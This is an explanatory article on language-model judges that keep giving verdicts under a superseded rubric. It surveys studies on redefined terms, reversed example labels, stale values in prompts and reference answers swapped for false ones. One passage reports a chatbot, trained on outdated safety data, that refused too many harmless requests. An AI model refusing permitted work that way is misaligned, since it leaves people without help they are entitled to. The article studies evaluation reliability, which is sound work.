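# Language-model judges that keep applying the old rubric after it is changed

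## How a judge can apply a rule that is no longer in its rubric

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares texts using a rubric, which contains the criteria, definitions and scale. Developers use judges where no program can check an answer mechanically, such as for summaries, medical advice, essays and refusals of dangerous requests. They revise a rubric when a criterion proves vague or the policy behind it changes. After a revision, a judge may still give the verdicts that the old wording called for, even though that wording is no longer in the rubric.

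### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a task, an answer and a rubric. The default prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is typical. It contains a conversation and one rubric item, and the judge returns a written explanation of whether the last reply meets the item, along with a true-or-false value named "criteria_met". Other judges return a number. In Ragas, an evaluation toolkit that *RubriX* (2026) describes, the user describes each score level, typically from 1 to 5, and the judge returns the level whose description best fits the answer. Others compare two answers and pick the better one.

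*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function J(p, x; r), where p is the prompt, x the response and r the rubric, and treats one model with two rubrics as two evaluators. An edit changes only the rubric, from r to r′, so the question is whether J(p, x; r′) differs from J(p, x; r) on the responses where it should.

Researchers add up such verdicts to compare models on a benchmark, and developers also use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to produce answers with higher rewards. The judge's verdict can supply the reward.

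### Why developers edit rubrics instead of relabelling data

The older way to supply a reward is to have people rate or rank answers and to train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. When the policy changes, some of those ratings reward the wrong behaviour, and somebody has to collect new ones. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that referred the user to a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Fixing even a small fault like this often means relabelling.

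Their alternative splits a policy into short yes-or-no propositions, such as "the completion contains a short apology". A grader model receives each proposition in a prompt with a few worked examples and answers yes or no. The probability of a yes becomes a feature φ, and the total reward is a weighted sum:

total reward = reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* concludes that developers can change or add rules without extensive retraining. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled 518 completions by hand to tune the grader's prompts, while annotators for the human-feedback baseline rated four completions for each of about 6,700 prompts.

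This is appealing because changing a sentence takes far less work than changing a dataset. But the main experiments of Mu and colleagues compare ways of training under a given policy, and don't test whether the grader's answers change when a proposition is edited. A real change to a rule would also make some of the 518 hand labels out of date.

If the verdicts do not follow the edit, an evaluation's published scores carry the new rubric's name but still measure the old rule. The damage is greater in training, where a chatbot keeps learning to satisfy a requirement its developers have dropped. Roy and colleagues warn that a flaw in a reusable rubric can spread through a benchmark, a filtering pipeline or a training run. A failed edit can spread the same way and is harder to notice, because anyone who checks the rubric finds the correct text.

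Most of the evidence on such failures comes from artificial rule changes. Experimenters reverse a criterion or swap the numbers on a scale, for example, so that they know which verdict is right. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reversing the criterion reversed the verdict in only 16.8% of cases in one test condition and 32.2% in another. By contrast, in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) raised the pass rate of correct outputs from 2% to 100% by changing only the rubric's content. Rubrics in practical use seldom change so drastically, and a team is more likely to narrow or widen a definition.

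### An example: "concise" redefined

Suppose a rubric requires answers to be concise and defines "concise" as "under 100 words". Its owners decide that length was never the problem and change the definition to "no repeated content, any length". The earlier definition is now the superseded wording. The judge then receives a 300-word answer that makes each point once.

| Answer | Old wording | New wording |
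|---|---|---|
| 300 words, no repetition | fail | pass |
| 60 words, one point made twice | pass | fail |
| 60 words, no repetition | pass | pass |
| 300 words, with repetition | fail | fail |

An item is discordant if its correct verdict differs between the two rubrics, as in the top two rows. An old-rule verdict is one that is right under the old rubric but wrong under the current one, such as failing the 300-word answer without repetition or passing the 60-word answer that repeats itself.

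A judge given a new prompt has no memory of the previous one. The rubric is part of the prompt, and *RubriX* notes that the judge reprocesses all of it for every judgment. An old rule can still affect the verdict in three ways: through the model's general training, through traces of the rule left elsewhere in the prompt, and through the labels used to train the judge.

### The old wording matches the prior reading

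The prior reading of a criterion is what the judge takes it to mean from training, before reading the supplied definition. In ordinary English, a concise text is short. The old definition, "under 100 words", fits that usage, but the new one, "any length", conflicts with it. A judge that fails the 300-word answer may be using the everyday meaning of "concise", in which case it would have failed the answer even if no rubric had ever set a word limit. Its verdict would still be an old-rule verdict by definition, although the old rubric didn't cause it.

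This weakness does not show until the rubric is edited. As long as the definition and the everyday sense lead to the same verdicts, high agreement with human graders cannot reveal which one the judge is applying.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, concludes that judges "do not reliably execute rubrics as formal decision rules" and instead imitate scoring from textual cues. This is consistent with the account above, but also with other explanations. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human raters where a level description pointed to something visible in the text. Elsewhere, their scores tended to differ from human scores in the same direction. The paper lists shared training priors, literal reading of the criterion and reluctance to award top levels as possible contributors, but its data cannot separate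 their effects. The distinction matters here because a judge that reads criteria too literally should have no trouble following an edited rubric.

### Old text or old graded examples remain in the prompt

A judge's prompt often contains more than the current rubric. It may also include a change log, earlier conversation turns that state the old rule, or sample answers with verdicts. Suppose the owners of the "concise" rubric rewrite the definition but forget to update the samples, so the prompt still marks a 140-word answer as "fail" even though it repeats nothing. That sample now contradicts the definition, and a judge that fails the 300-word answer is being consistent with the sample.

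The best evidence on how models handle outdated text in a prompt comes from tasks other than grading. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of updates to one variable, such as a meal preference, and asked for its current value. They use the term "stale binding" for answers that give an earlier value. Stale binding accounted for 331 of the 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without updates. In a related test on dialogues, the model's internal state still contained the current value when its answer was wrong. A linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the internal state as input) gave that value an average probability of 84.8% in those cases. The researchers attribute the error to attention, the mechanism that weights parts of the prompt, favouring the old values.

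Mentioning the old value close to the question made old-value answers much more common, at 75.5% to 94.5% of dialogues. Marking the mention as historical lowered the rate to 25.5%. Wang and Sun (2025) likewise report in *Unable to Forget* that instructions to ignore earlier input had limited success. A note in the rubric saying that version 1 no longer applies may therefore reduce the problem without eliminating it.

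This is a modest worry, though, for strong models and a single edit. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly in a test where each prompt contained 256 outdated values. A rubric with one replaced line is far closer to that test than to the logs of 2,048 operations on which frontier models failed. On those logs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18.

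Graded examples left over from the old rubric may be the more practical danger. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B that decided whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference. They kept the same 200 answers and varied the four graded examples in the prompt. When three of the four examples were graded "yes", the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. When only one example was graded "yes", the judge accepted 58.0%. A second dataset showed the same one-sided jump.

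The jump comes from one set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types. The experiment changed the balance of verdicts in the examples rather than the rule behind them, but it does show that examples can change a judge's verdicts on identical answers. If the asymmetry holds more widely, a leftover "pass" would do more harm than the leftover "fail" in the "concise" rubric.

### The judge learned from labels made under the old rule

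Some judges have the old rule in their weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how conventional safety classifiers are trained. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns to separate safe from unsafe content but is not given the policy. Changing the policy then requires retraining the classifier. A "concise" classifier trained on answers sorted by word count will fail the 300-word answer whatever its owners write in their documentation.

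The model that OpenAI released with that announcement takes the policy as an input, so developers can revise the text without retraining. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. OpenAI derived the approach from an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts on policy-labelling tasks. A judge can therefore read the current rubric and still have habits it learned from labels. Those habits would favour failing the 300-word answer even though the rubric in the prompt favours passing it.

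Mu and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward model built on outdated safety data, and it refused too many harmless requests. Adding the rule-based reward reduced those refusals by 10%. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that four fine-tuned judges did best on the grading scheme they were trained on and much worse on others. Those schemes differed in format, such as scoring one answer or choosing between two, so the result is only indirect evidence of how a judge responds when a definition in its rubric is edited.

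### Other reasons for an unchanged verdict

An unchanged verdict does not prove that the judge is still applying the old rule. The edit may not affect the item, as in the bottom two rows of the table, or it may change the result on one criterion but not the overall verdict. Many checklists fail an answer if it misses a single check, so a 300-word answer with a factual error fails however the judge now interprets "concise". This can hide much of what the judge decided on individual checks. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed check, without changing the judge's answer to any check, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

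Random variation is another possible explanation. A judge that applies the new definition nine times in ten will sometimes fail the 300-word answer, and one run isn't enough to tell whether it does so consistently. Roy and colleagues repeated the same comparisons with rubrics from six sources. Even with the most stable source, the winner changed 13.9% of the time.

When a judge compares two answers, it can favor whichever comes first and so name the same winner before and after the rubric is edited. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence of this position bias across 12 judge models. It adds that a verdict on one criterion can change depending on the other criteria in the same call.

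A judge may also pass everything. When Asgari and colleagues asked for a free-form verdict on security reports, with no checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that was missing a required finding. In the "concise" case, a lenient judge appears to follow the new definition when it passes the 300-word answer and the old one when it passes the repetitive 60-word answer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that changing the judge model can also shift scores and reorder answers, even when the standard stays the same. If a team upgrades the model and edits the rubric at the same time, it cannot tell from the scores alone which change caused which differences.

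Finally, the edit may be ambiguous. If the 300-word answer ended with a sentence that summed it up, a judge could fail it by reading the new rule strictly and counting that sentence as repeated content. People also disagree when a rule leaves something open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners gave one essay 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0 because the marking regulation did not say how to treat a missing section number. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) documents judges that pick a winner even where the rubric supports either answer. Redrafting the rubric does not reliably solve the problem, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels brought judges closer to one another but not to people. The owners of the rubric have to agree that the 300-word answer deserves a pass before anyone can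 attribute a fail to the old rule.

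## When models are told that a familiar term or rule has changed

A judge that fails the 300-word answer under the new definition of "concise" may be relying on the word's usual meaning. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, and they have studied such conflicts in other tasks since at least 2021. In most of their experiments, the model answers questions, labels sentences or follows instructions rather than grading. The results show how readily models set aside what they have learned, but they apply to rubric edits only by analogy.

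### Facts swapped in a passage

An early method was to change a fact in a passage and ask about it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. A model should answer "Taiwan" if it follows the passage and "Germany" if it relies on its training. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls such substitution the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge.

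The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap, and computed a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

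The main model was T5, trained to answer questions from passages. One version rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Another, trained on questions about news, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied more on memory. On questions from the training set, the ratio measuring this reliance rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

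The model's answers were also unstable when the new name did not conflict with known facts. When the researchers replaced "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", or made similar harmless changes, at least 15% of the answers matched neither the original name nor its replacement. Some of these answers were other forms of the original name, which strict matching did not count. A test of a rubric edit still needs a similar comparison, in which a rule is reworded without changing its meaning. If the judge changes many verdicts after the rewording, the verdicts that change after a real edit are weak evidence that it has understood the edit.

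Longpre and colleagues removed most of the reliance on memory by adding passages with swapped answers to the training data. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set, and the model also became better at ordinary news questions it had not trained on.

### A redefined symbol

Owners who edit a rubric usually change a definition, not a fact. A closer test of this is Redefine, one of the 11 winning entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Each of its 1,244 items contains a new meaning for a common symbol or word, followed by a simple question that depends on that meaning.

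One item contains the instruction "Redefine π as 462" and a question about the first digit of π. The two options are 4, which follows from the new definition, and 3, which follows from the usual one. The researchers score the model on the probability it assigns to each option as the next piece of text, rather than on a written answer, and rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 4 a probability of 0.02 and 3 a probability of 0.06, with the rest spread over other words. After rescaling, these become 0.25 and 0.75, so 3 counts as the model's choice. Its loss, the penalty for a poor prediction, is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the rescaled probability of 4 were 1, the loss would be 0.

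Crowd workers found this easy, agreeing with the intended answer on every item in a sample of at least 50. In every model series, the largest model scored below the smallest. The smallest models all beat the 50% expected from guessing, but over half of the largest scored 50% or lower.

Accuracy well below 50% means that the model applies the old meaning more often than the new one. Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that applies the new meaning half the time gets the same score as one that is guessing.

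A second entry, Memo Trap, tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a familiar phrase. For example, the model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the memorized "fonder". GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

These results overstate the problem for current judges. Most of the models in the contest had only learned to predict text and had not been trained to follow instructions like "Redefine π as 462". Instruction training did not always help, however. In another entry, models had to copy a sentence without correcting its mistakes, and performance fell more sharply with size in two series that had received such training. *Inverse Scaling* also relies on trends that later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in still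 larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend became U-shaped or flat on all 11.

### Reversed labels in the examples

A prompt can also convey a new rule through examples alone. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models sentences with reversed labels, so that praise, for example, was labeled "negative", and then asked them to label new sentences. They gave 16 examples for each label and tested 100 new items in each of six datasets.

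The researchers scored the answers against the usual labels, so a low score means the model followed the reversed examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal examples and 22.5% with fully reversed ones. Since there were only two labels, it must have given the reversed label about 77.5% of the time. Small models barely changed their answers.

Here the larger models were better at dropping the usual meaning, which seems to contradict the Redefine results. The number of examples may explain the difference, since the π item states the new rule in one sentence, whereas Wei and colleagues illustrated it with 32 examples. The effect of one worked example on the Inverse Scaling tasks is consistent with this explanation. If examples convey an unfamiliar rule better than a sentence does, a team that redefines "concise" should add new graded answers as well as new wording.

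Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, helped Google's PaLM learn a new rule under a neutral name but made it harder to give a familiar name a new meaning. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, did better than PaLM when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". When the labels were fully reversed, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell to 31%, so it was mostly following the reversed ones, while Flan-PaLM never followed them better than chance. A rubric's owners might therefore do better to retire the word "concise" than to redefine it, although this experiment doesn't test that.

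The effect isn't inevitable. OpenAI also trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, and text-davinci-002, which the researchers class in that family, reversed most of its answers. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training with arbitrary symbols as labels. Although this training included no reversed labels, it brought instruction-tuned models back up to the level of guessing or slightly above it, which is still far from following the new rule reliably.

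### Instructions that go against training habits

More recent models do much better at unusual instructions, but they still fail often. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask for things the usual training examples discourage, such as code without comments or deliberate typing errors. The researchers use the prompts to measure how well a model follows instructions unlike those in its training, and do not claim that people need such answers.

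The item type closest to a rubric edit changes the instructions partway through a single prompt. One example starts with a question about types of gemstones, cancels it and replaces it with one about how gold forms, then cancels that too. After several more changes, the only remaining question is how many sides a triangle has, and a long passage about gemstones follows. On the English items of this type, OpenAI's o3 scored 84.57%, GPT-5 scored 78.40% and Claude Opus 4 scored 61.11%. The smaller Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 39.51%.

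There are only 54 such items in each language, and the results depend on the language. Claude Opus 4 scored 79.63% in Chinese, 18.5 points above its English score. Some items are also open to interpretation. One prompt contains an instruction to summarize a passage, then a later instruction not to summarize "for now" but to repeat the text below with three emojis. Claude Opus 4 summarized the first passage and added emojis to the second. The researchers counted this as a failure to follow the change, but a reader could take the second instruction to apply only to the second text. A rubric edit can be just as unclear about its scope, for example if someone redefines "concise" without specifying whether an older length limit elsewhere in the rubric still applies.

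Another type of item gives the model a false passage and asks for an answer based only on it. In one passage, H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, so the correct answer is Wells. Claude Opus 4 scored 85.19% on the English items of this type, compared with 47.47% on those that forbid the usual formatting, such as lists and paragraph breaks. The model seems better at repeating a false fact from a passage than at dropping its usual formatting. But the two tasks also differ in length, and a long answer can fail because of one stray paragraph break.

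A model that fails on one attempt may still be able to follow the instruction. When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and kept the best, four of five models approached or passed a score of 90.

*Inverse IFEval* used judges to score the answers, and those judges had to accept things that a judge would normally mark down, such as wrong answers given on request. The first judge agreed with expert-verified scores 88% of the time. The researchers raised this to 98% by choosing the most accurate judge for each type of prompt, changing the template, explaining the scoring logic in more detail and adding sample gradings. The improvement suggests that careful prompting can get a judge to apply unconventional standards. However, the overall figure doesn't show how many of the first judge's errors came from its usual standards, or which of the changes helped most.

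*Inverse IFEval* tested models from 2025 or earlier. Evidence on 2026 models comes from a task less similar to judging with a changed rubric. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions about altered worlds, such as one in which smartphones never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The researchers list drifting from the stated premise as a recurring fault.

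Half of GPT-5.5's score measures whether an answer's text supports the causal links in it, and the other half comes from a rubric that also covers things like uncertainty and completeness. An answer can therefore lose many points while staying within the premise, so the score does not mean that GPT-5.5 ignores a third of new rules. The result shows that long answers in an altered setting remain difficult, but it is little evidence about how models handle a short definition in a rubric.

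### When the old and new versions share a prompt

Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material makes later material harder to recall. Wang and Sun tested language models for this by listing successive values for a set of categories. In one example, the category "visual art" takes the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and seascape in turn, mixed in with updates to other categories. The model has to give the latest value, seascape.

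The experiments used 46 categories and between 3 and 400 values for each. Accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time the number of values doubled. Prompt length did not fully explain the drop. With the text held at a fixed length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% when it had to report all 46.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models. Average accuracy fell from about 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Of the errors, 56.1% were earlier values of the right category and 0.2% were values that had never appeared. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relation between size and resistance. The later study covers more models but relies on estimated sizes for the proprietary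 ones, so neither study settles the question.

In Wang and Sun's test, an instruction to forget earlier values barely improved accuracy, but it did shift the errors, which clustered on the values just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented reply, then starting a new user message with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 150 values about as well as it had handled 30 to 45 without it. The old values were still in the prompt, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively suppressing them.

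These experiments tested recall and used no judges, so any conclusion about old graded examples beside a new rubric is an inference. A prompt with one new definition and four old examples is at the easy end of what they tested, so the judge should have little trouble finding the current wording.

Unlike an outdated value, a graded example shows the judge how to decide a case, and the reversed-label experiments suggest that enough examples can outweigh the ordinary meaning of a word. Those experiments had no written rule that contradicted the examples, so they don't show which the judge would follow if a rubric contained both. Since notes about ignoring old text work poorly, it is safer to regrade the examples under the new rule or delete them. If they have to stay in the record, a fresh prompt without them avoids the problem.

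### What reasoning before the answer changes

The model could not reason before answering the π item, because the researchers only compared the probabilities of two digits. Writing out its reasoning first lets a model restate the new definition and then apply it, and this generally helps with unusual instructions. *Inverse IFEval* compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, and the English scores show how much the effect depends on the task.

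| Type of prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions changed partway through | 59.26% | 64.81% |
| Answers based on a false passage | 51.85% | 68.52% |
| Usual formatting forbidden | 21.72% | 57.91% |
| Flawed question with no correct option | 34.81% | 5.93% |
| All eight types | 40.28% | 54.22% |

The largest gain in the table is on formatting, and the gain on changed instructions is modest. On flawed questions, the thinking version did much worse. An error by Claude Opus 4, also in its thinking mode, suggests one way this can happen. Asked for the weight of an empty cup, it correctly calculated 75 grams, noticed that 75 was not among the options, and chose 45 grams anyway. A judge could fail similarly by explaining the new rule correctly and then giving a verdict that contradicts it. Anyone checking a judge after a rubric change should therefore compare its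 verdict with its reasoning.

Reasoning did little to help models recall the latest value after many old ones. Wang and Sun compared four models with their reasoning versions, and in three cases the reasoning version did no better or did worse. When asked where the answer was, the models correctly said it was at the end, but their accuracy did not improve. Chattaraj and Raj found that o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, ranked first of 39 models at recalling the first value in a list and 35th at recalling the latest.

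The o1 result should be read with some caution. The model scored 22.0 for recalling the latest value, on a scale with a maximum of about 188. A model would get that score if it were always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more. Failure with so few values might have a cause other than interference, and Wang and Sun report that their reasoning models ran out of output on longer lists.

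### Why the results may not carry over to grading

Once a model accepts the new definition, finding the first digit of 462 takes one step. Applying "no repeated content, any length" takes more work, because the judge has to read 300 words and decide whether two sentences make the same point. Even a judge that succeeds on Redefine may fully accept the new definition and still wrongly mark an answer as failing because it mistakes a related point for a repetition.

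In the Germany and Taiwan test, a confused model could answer "France", which the researchers could tell apart from a memorized answer. A judge that can only pass or fail an answer has no third option that would reveal confusion. If it misreads the 300-word answer and fails it, the verdict is the same as if it had applied the old word limit. Pass-or-fail results can therefore make the old rule look more persistent than it is, unless the test also includes answers that the old rule would pass but a judge that simply tends to fail answers would not.

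Models may also have better grounds for resisting a false fact than for resisting a new definition. The United States did not declare war on Taiwan in 1917, so a model that rejects the claim is accurate. But a rubric's owners can define "concise" however they need to. Rubric edits should therefore be easier for a judge to follow than swapped facts, or than the reference answers in related experiments that contradict the judge's training.

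On the other hand, a rubric gives less warning of a change. The π prompt states that it is redefining something, and the prompts in *Inverse IFEval* often explicitly cancel an earlier request. An edited rubric usually just gives the new definition under the old name, so a judge that skims the definition and relies on the name will miss the change. The judge might do better if the rubric said outright that length does not count against an answer.

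## Reference answers swapped for ones the judge believes false

Many judges grade answers to factual questions by whether they agree with a reference answer, which the test's owners have recorded as correct. Replacing the reference therefore changes which grades are right, much as editing a rubric does. In a 2026 experiment, researchers replaced true references with false ones and checked whether judges graded by the reference in the prompt or by their prior knowledge.

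Swapping the reference answers applies the swapped facts of earlier knowledge-conflict research to grading, so it is closer to a rubric edit than a question about the first digit of π is. But it isn't a revision, because each prompt contained only one reference. If a judge graded as though the reference had not been swapped, it was most likely relying on its own knowledge.

### Four pairings of reference and answer

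For every question, the researchers prepared two references and two answers. The original reference, rᵒ, comes from the dataset, and the swapped reference, rˢ, replaces it. The original answer, cᵒ, agrees with rᵒ, and the swapped answer, cˢ, agrees with rˢ. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and one swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor.

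| Reference in the prompt | Answer to grade | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct |

A judge can do this without knowing the book, because it only has to check whether the two names match. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain its grade for the answer "Bing Russell" when the reference was also "Bing Russell", it wrote that the reference was wrong, that the answer repeated the mistake and that the right answer was Shere Khan. It then marked the answer incorrect.

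The researchers measure such failures with an accuracy gap that they call RPAG:

RPAG = ½[A(rᵒ, cᵒ) + A(rᵒ, cˢ)] − ½[A(rˢ, cᵒ) + A(rˢ, cˢ)]

Here A(r, c) is the percentage of questions on which the judge gives the correct grade for that pairing. The first half of the formula is the judge's accuracy with original references, and the second half is its accuracy with swapped ones. If a judge scores 98% with original references and 50% with swapped ones, its RPAG is 48 points. A judge that ignored the reference and graded only by its own knowledge would have an RPAG of 100 points if that knowledge were always correct.

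A gap of about 50 could come from guessing, as with the redefined symbols, or from a judge that marks every answer incorrect when the reference looks false. Such a judge would be right about Shere Khan and wrong about Bing Russell. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires the separate results for each pairing.

### What thirteen judges did with a false reference

The researchers tested three Llama models, seven Qwen models and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). They drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (questions about famous and obscure entities) and SciQ (science exam questions). They took another 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time.

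The grading prompt came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions. The judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The prompt labels the reference the "gold target" and defines a correct answer as one that contains the target's important information and doesn't contradict it. The examples in the prompt all use a true target, the names of Barack Obama's daughters, so a judge could reach the grades they give by checking answers against either the target or the facts.

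Most of the swaps were random. A type-preserving swap replaces the reference answer with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. A type-changing swap uses an answer of a different type, so the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy becomes "to preserve slavery". The researchers also had GPT-5 write wrong answers that a person might plausibly give by mistake.

The table below shows how five of the judges scored on SciQ with type-preserving random swaps. The last two columns show how often each judge graded each answer correctly when the reference was false.

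| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Original answer marked incorrect | Swapped answer marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

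For the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, the last two columns average 84.5%, not the reported 85.2%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B usually marked answers incorrect, whether the answers agreed with the original reference or the swapped one. They were therefore not simply grading by the original reference, since they would then have passed the answers that agreed with it. They seem to have required an answer both to match the reference given and to be true, which is impossible when that reference is false.

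A judge could do the same with an edited rubric. Under the new definition of "concise", it might fail the 300-word answer for its length and the 60-word answer for repeating itself. Only the first verdict follows the old rule. A team that tested only the long answer would conclude that the judge had ignored the edit, when it had added the new requirement to the old one.

Llama-3.3-70B came closer to grading by the original reference, because it was wrong more often than right on both kinds of answer. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B made the opposite error to GPT-4o. It accepted nearly all the answers that matched the false reference, but it did not mark the original answer incorrect about a quarter of the time. Some of those errors may have been grades of "not attempted" instead of passes.

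### Evidence that the judge's beliefs cause the failure

The researchers attribute the gap to the judges' own knowledge. Their most direct test uses questions where the judge's answer differs from the dataset's. They replaced the dataset's answer with the judge's, so the new reference matched what the judge believed. For example, on a question asking for the word that means separation of church and state, they replaced "separationism" with GPT-4o's answer, "secularism". The gap almost disappeared with these swaps.

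This rules out the possibility that judges have trouble with any reference that differs from the dataset's, but it doesn't completely separate belief from plausibility. "Secularism" is a sensible answer to the question, while a random swap usually produces nonsense, so the control removes both the nonsense and the conflict with the judge's beliefs.

A gap near zero is also slightly odd if belief is all that matters. In this test, the judge disagrees with the original reference. A judge that always trusted itself would do badly with "separationism" and well with "secularism", so its RPAG should be well below zero. The judges may hold their beliefs weakly on these questions, or accept either answer as reasonable. The sample is also unusual, because each judge was tested only on questions where it disagreed with the dataset. For GPT-4o, that left 96 of the SciQ questions.

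The gap also grew with the popularity of the replacement entity. Replacing John Hurt with Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man* should create a strong conflict, because a model has a lot of information about Johnson and his films. It probably has much less about Jeong Ji-u, the name that replaced Karpal Singh in a question about the Malaysian politician Ramkarpal Singh's father. The researchers suggest that judges are more likely to defer to the reference when they have little information about the new name. This test provides almost no evidence about SciQ, which supplied only four of its questions.

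FreshQA classifies questions by how quickly their answers change. Averaged over the thirteen judges, the gap was smaller for fast-changing facts than for stable ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that models hold weaker beliefs about things that change. But a model may also have learned that its information on such questions goes out of date, in which case deferring to the reference is sensible even if its belief is strong. Either way, a judge might more readily accept an edit to a criterion about something it expects to vary, such as a company's refund policy.

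The researchers also read 100 explanations by GPT-4o, 50 for each type of random swap. They chose cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly without explaining itself but incorrectly when it had to reason first. In every explanation, GPT-4o appealed to facts that contradicted the reference. These examples illustrate the failures, but because of how they were selected, they can't show how often GPT-4o reasons this way. The explanations also may not reveal what produced the grades.

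Together, these tests make belief a convincing explanation for much of the gap. The popularity and freshness comparisons are particularly useful because they vary the likely strength of the judge's belief without making the swapped reference match its own answer.

### Prompts that were meant to help

The researchers tried several changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. In a "direct" prompt, they warned the judge that the gold target might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade only by the target. In a chain-of-thought prompt, they asked for up to five short points of reasoning before the grade. For self-consistency, they had the judge grade each answer five times with some randomness and used the majority grade. Finally, they combined chain of thought with self-consistency.

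The table gives the RPAG for type-preserving swaps, in percentage points, so lower numbers are better.

| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Self-consistency | 38.6 | 47.2 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |

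The direct prompt was the only one that helped on every dataset. It cut the gap by 30% to 40% with these swaps and by 22% to 30% with type-changing ones. That is a worthwhile gain from a few extra sentences, but GPT-4o still had a gap of 34.1 points on SciQ. A rubric's owners could similarly tell the judge to apply their definition of "concise" even if it normally uses the word differently. The experiment doesn't show how much this would help, since it tested the prompt only with facts.

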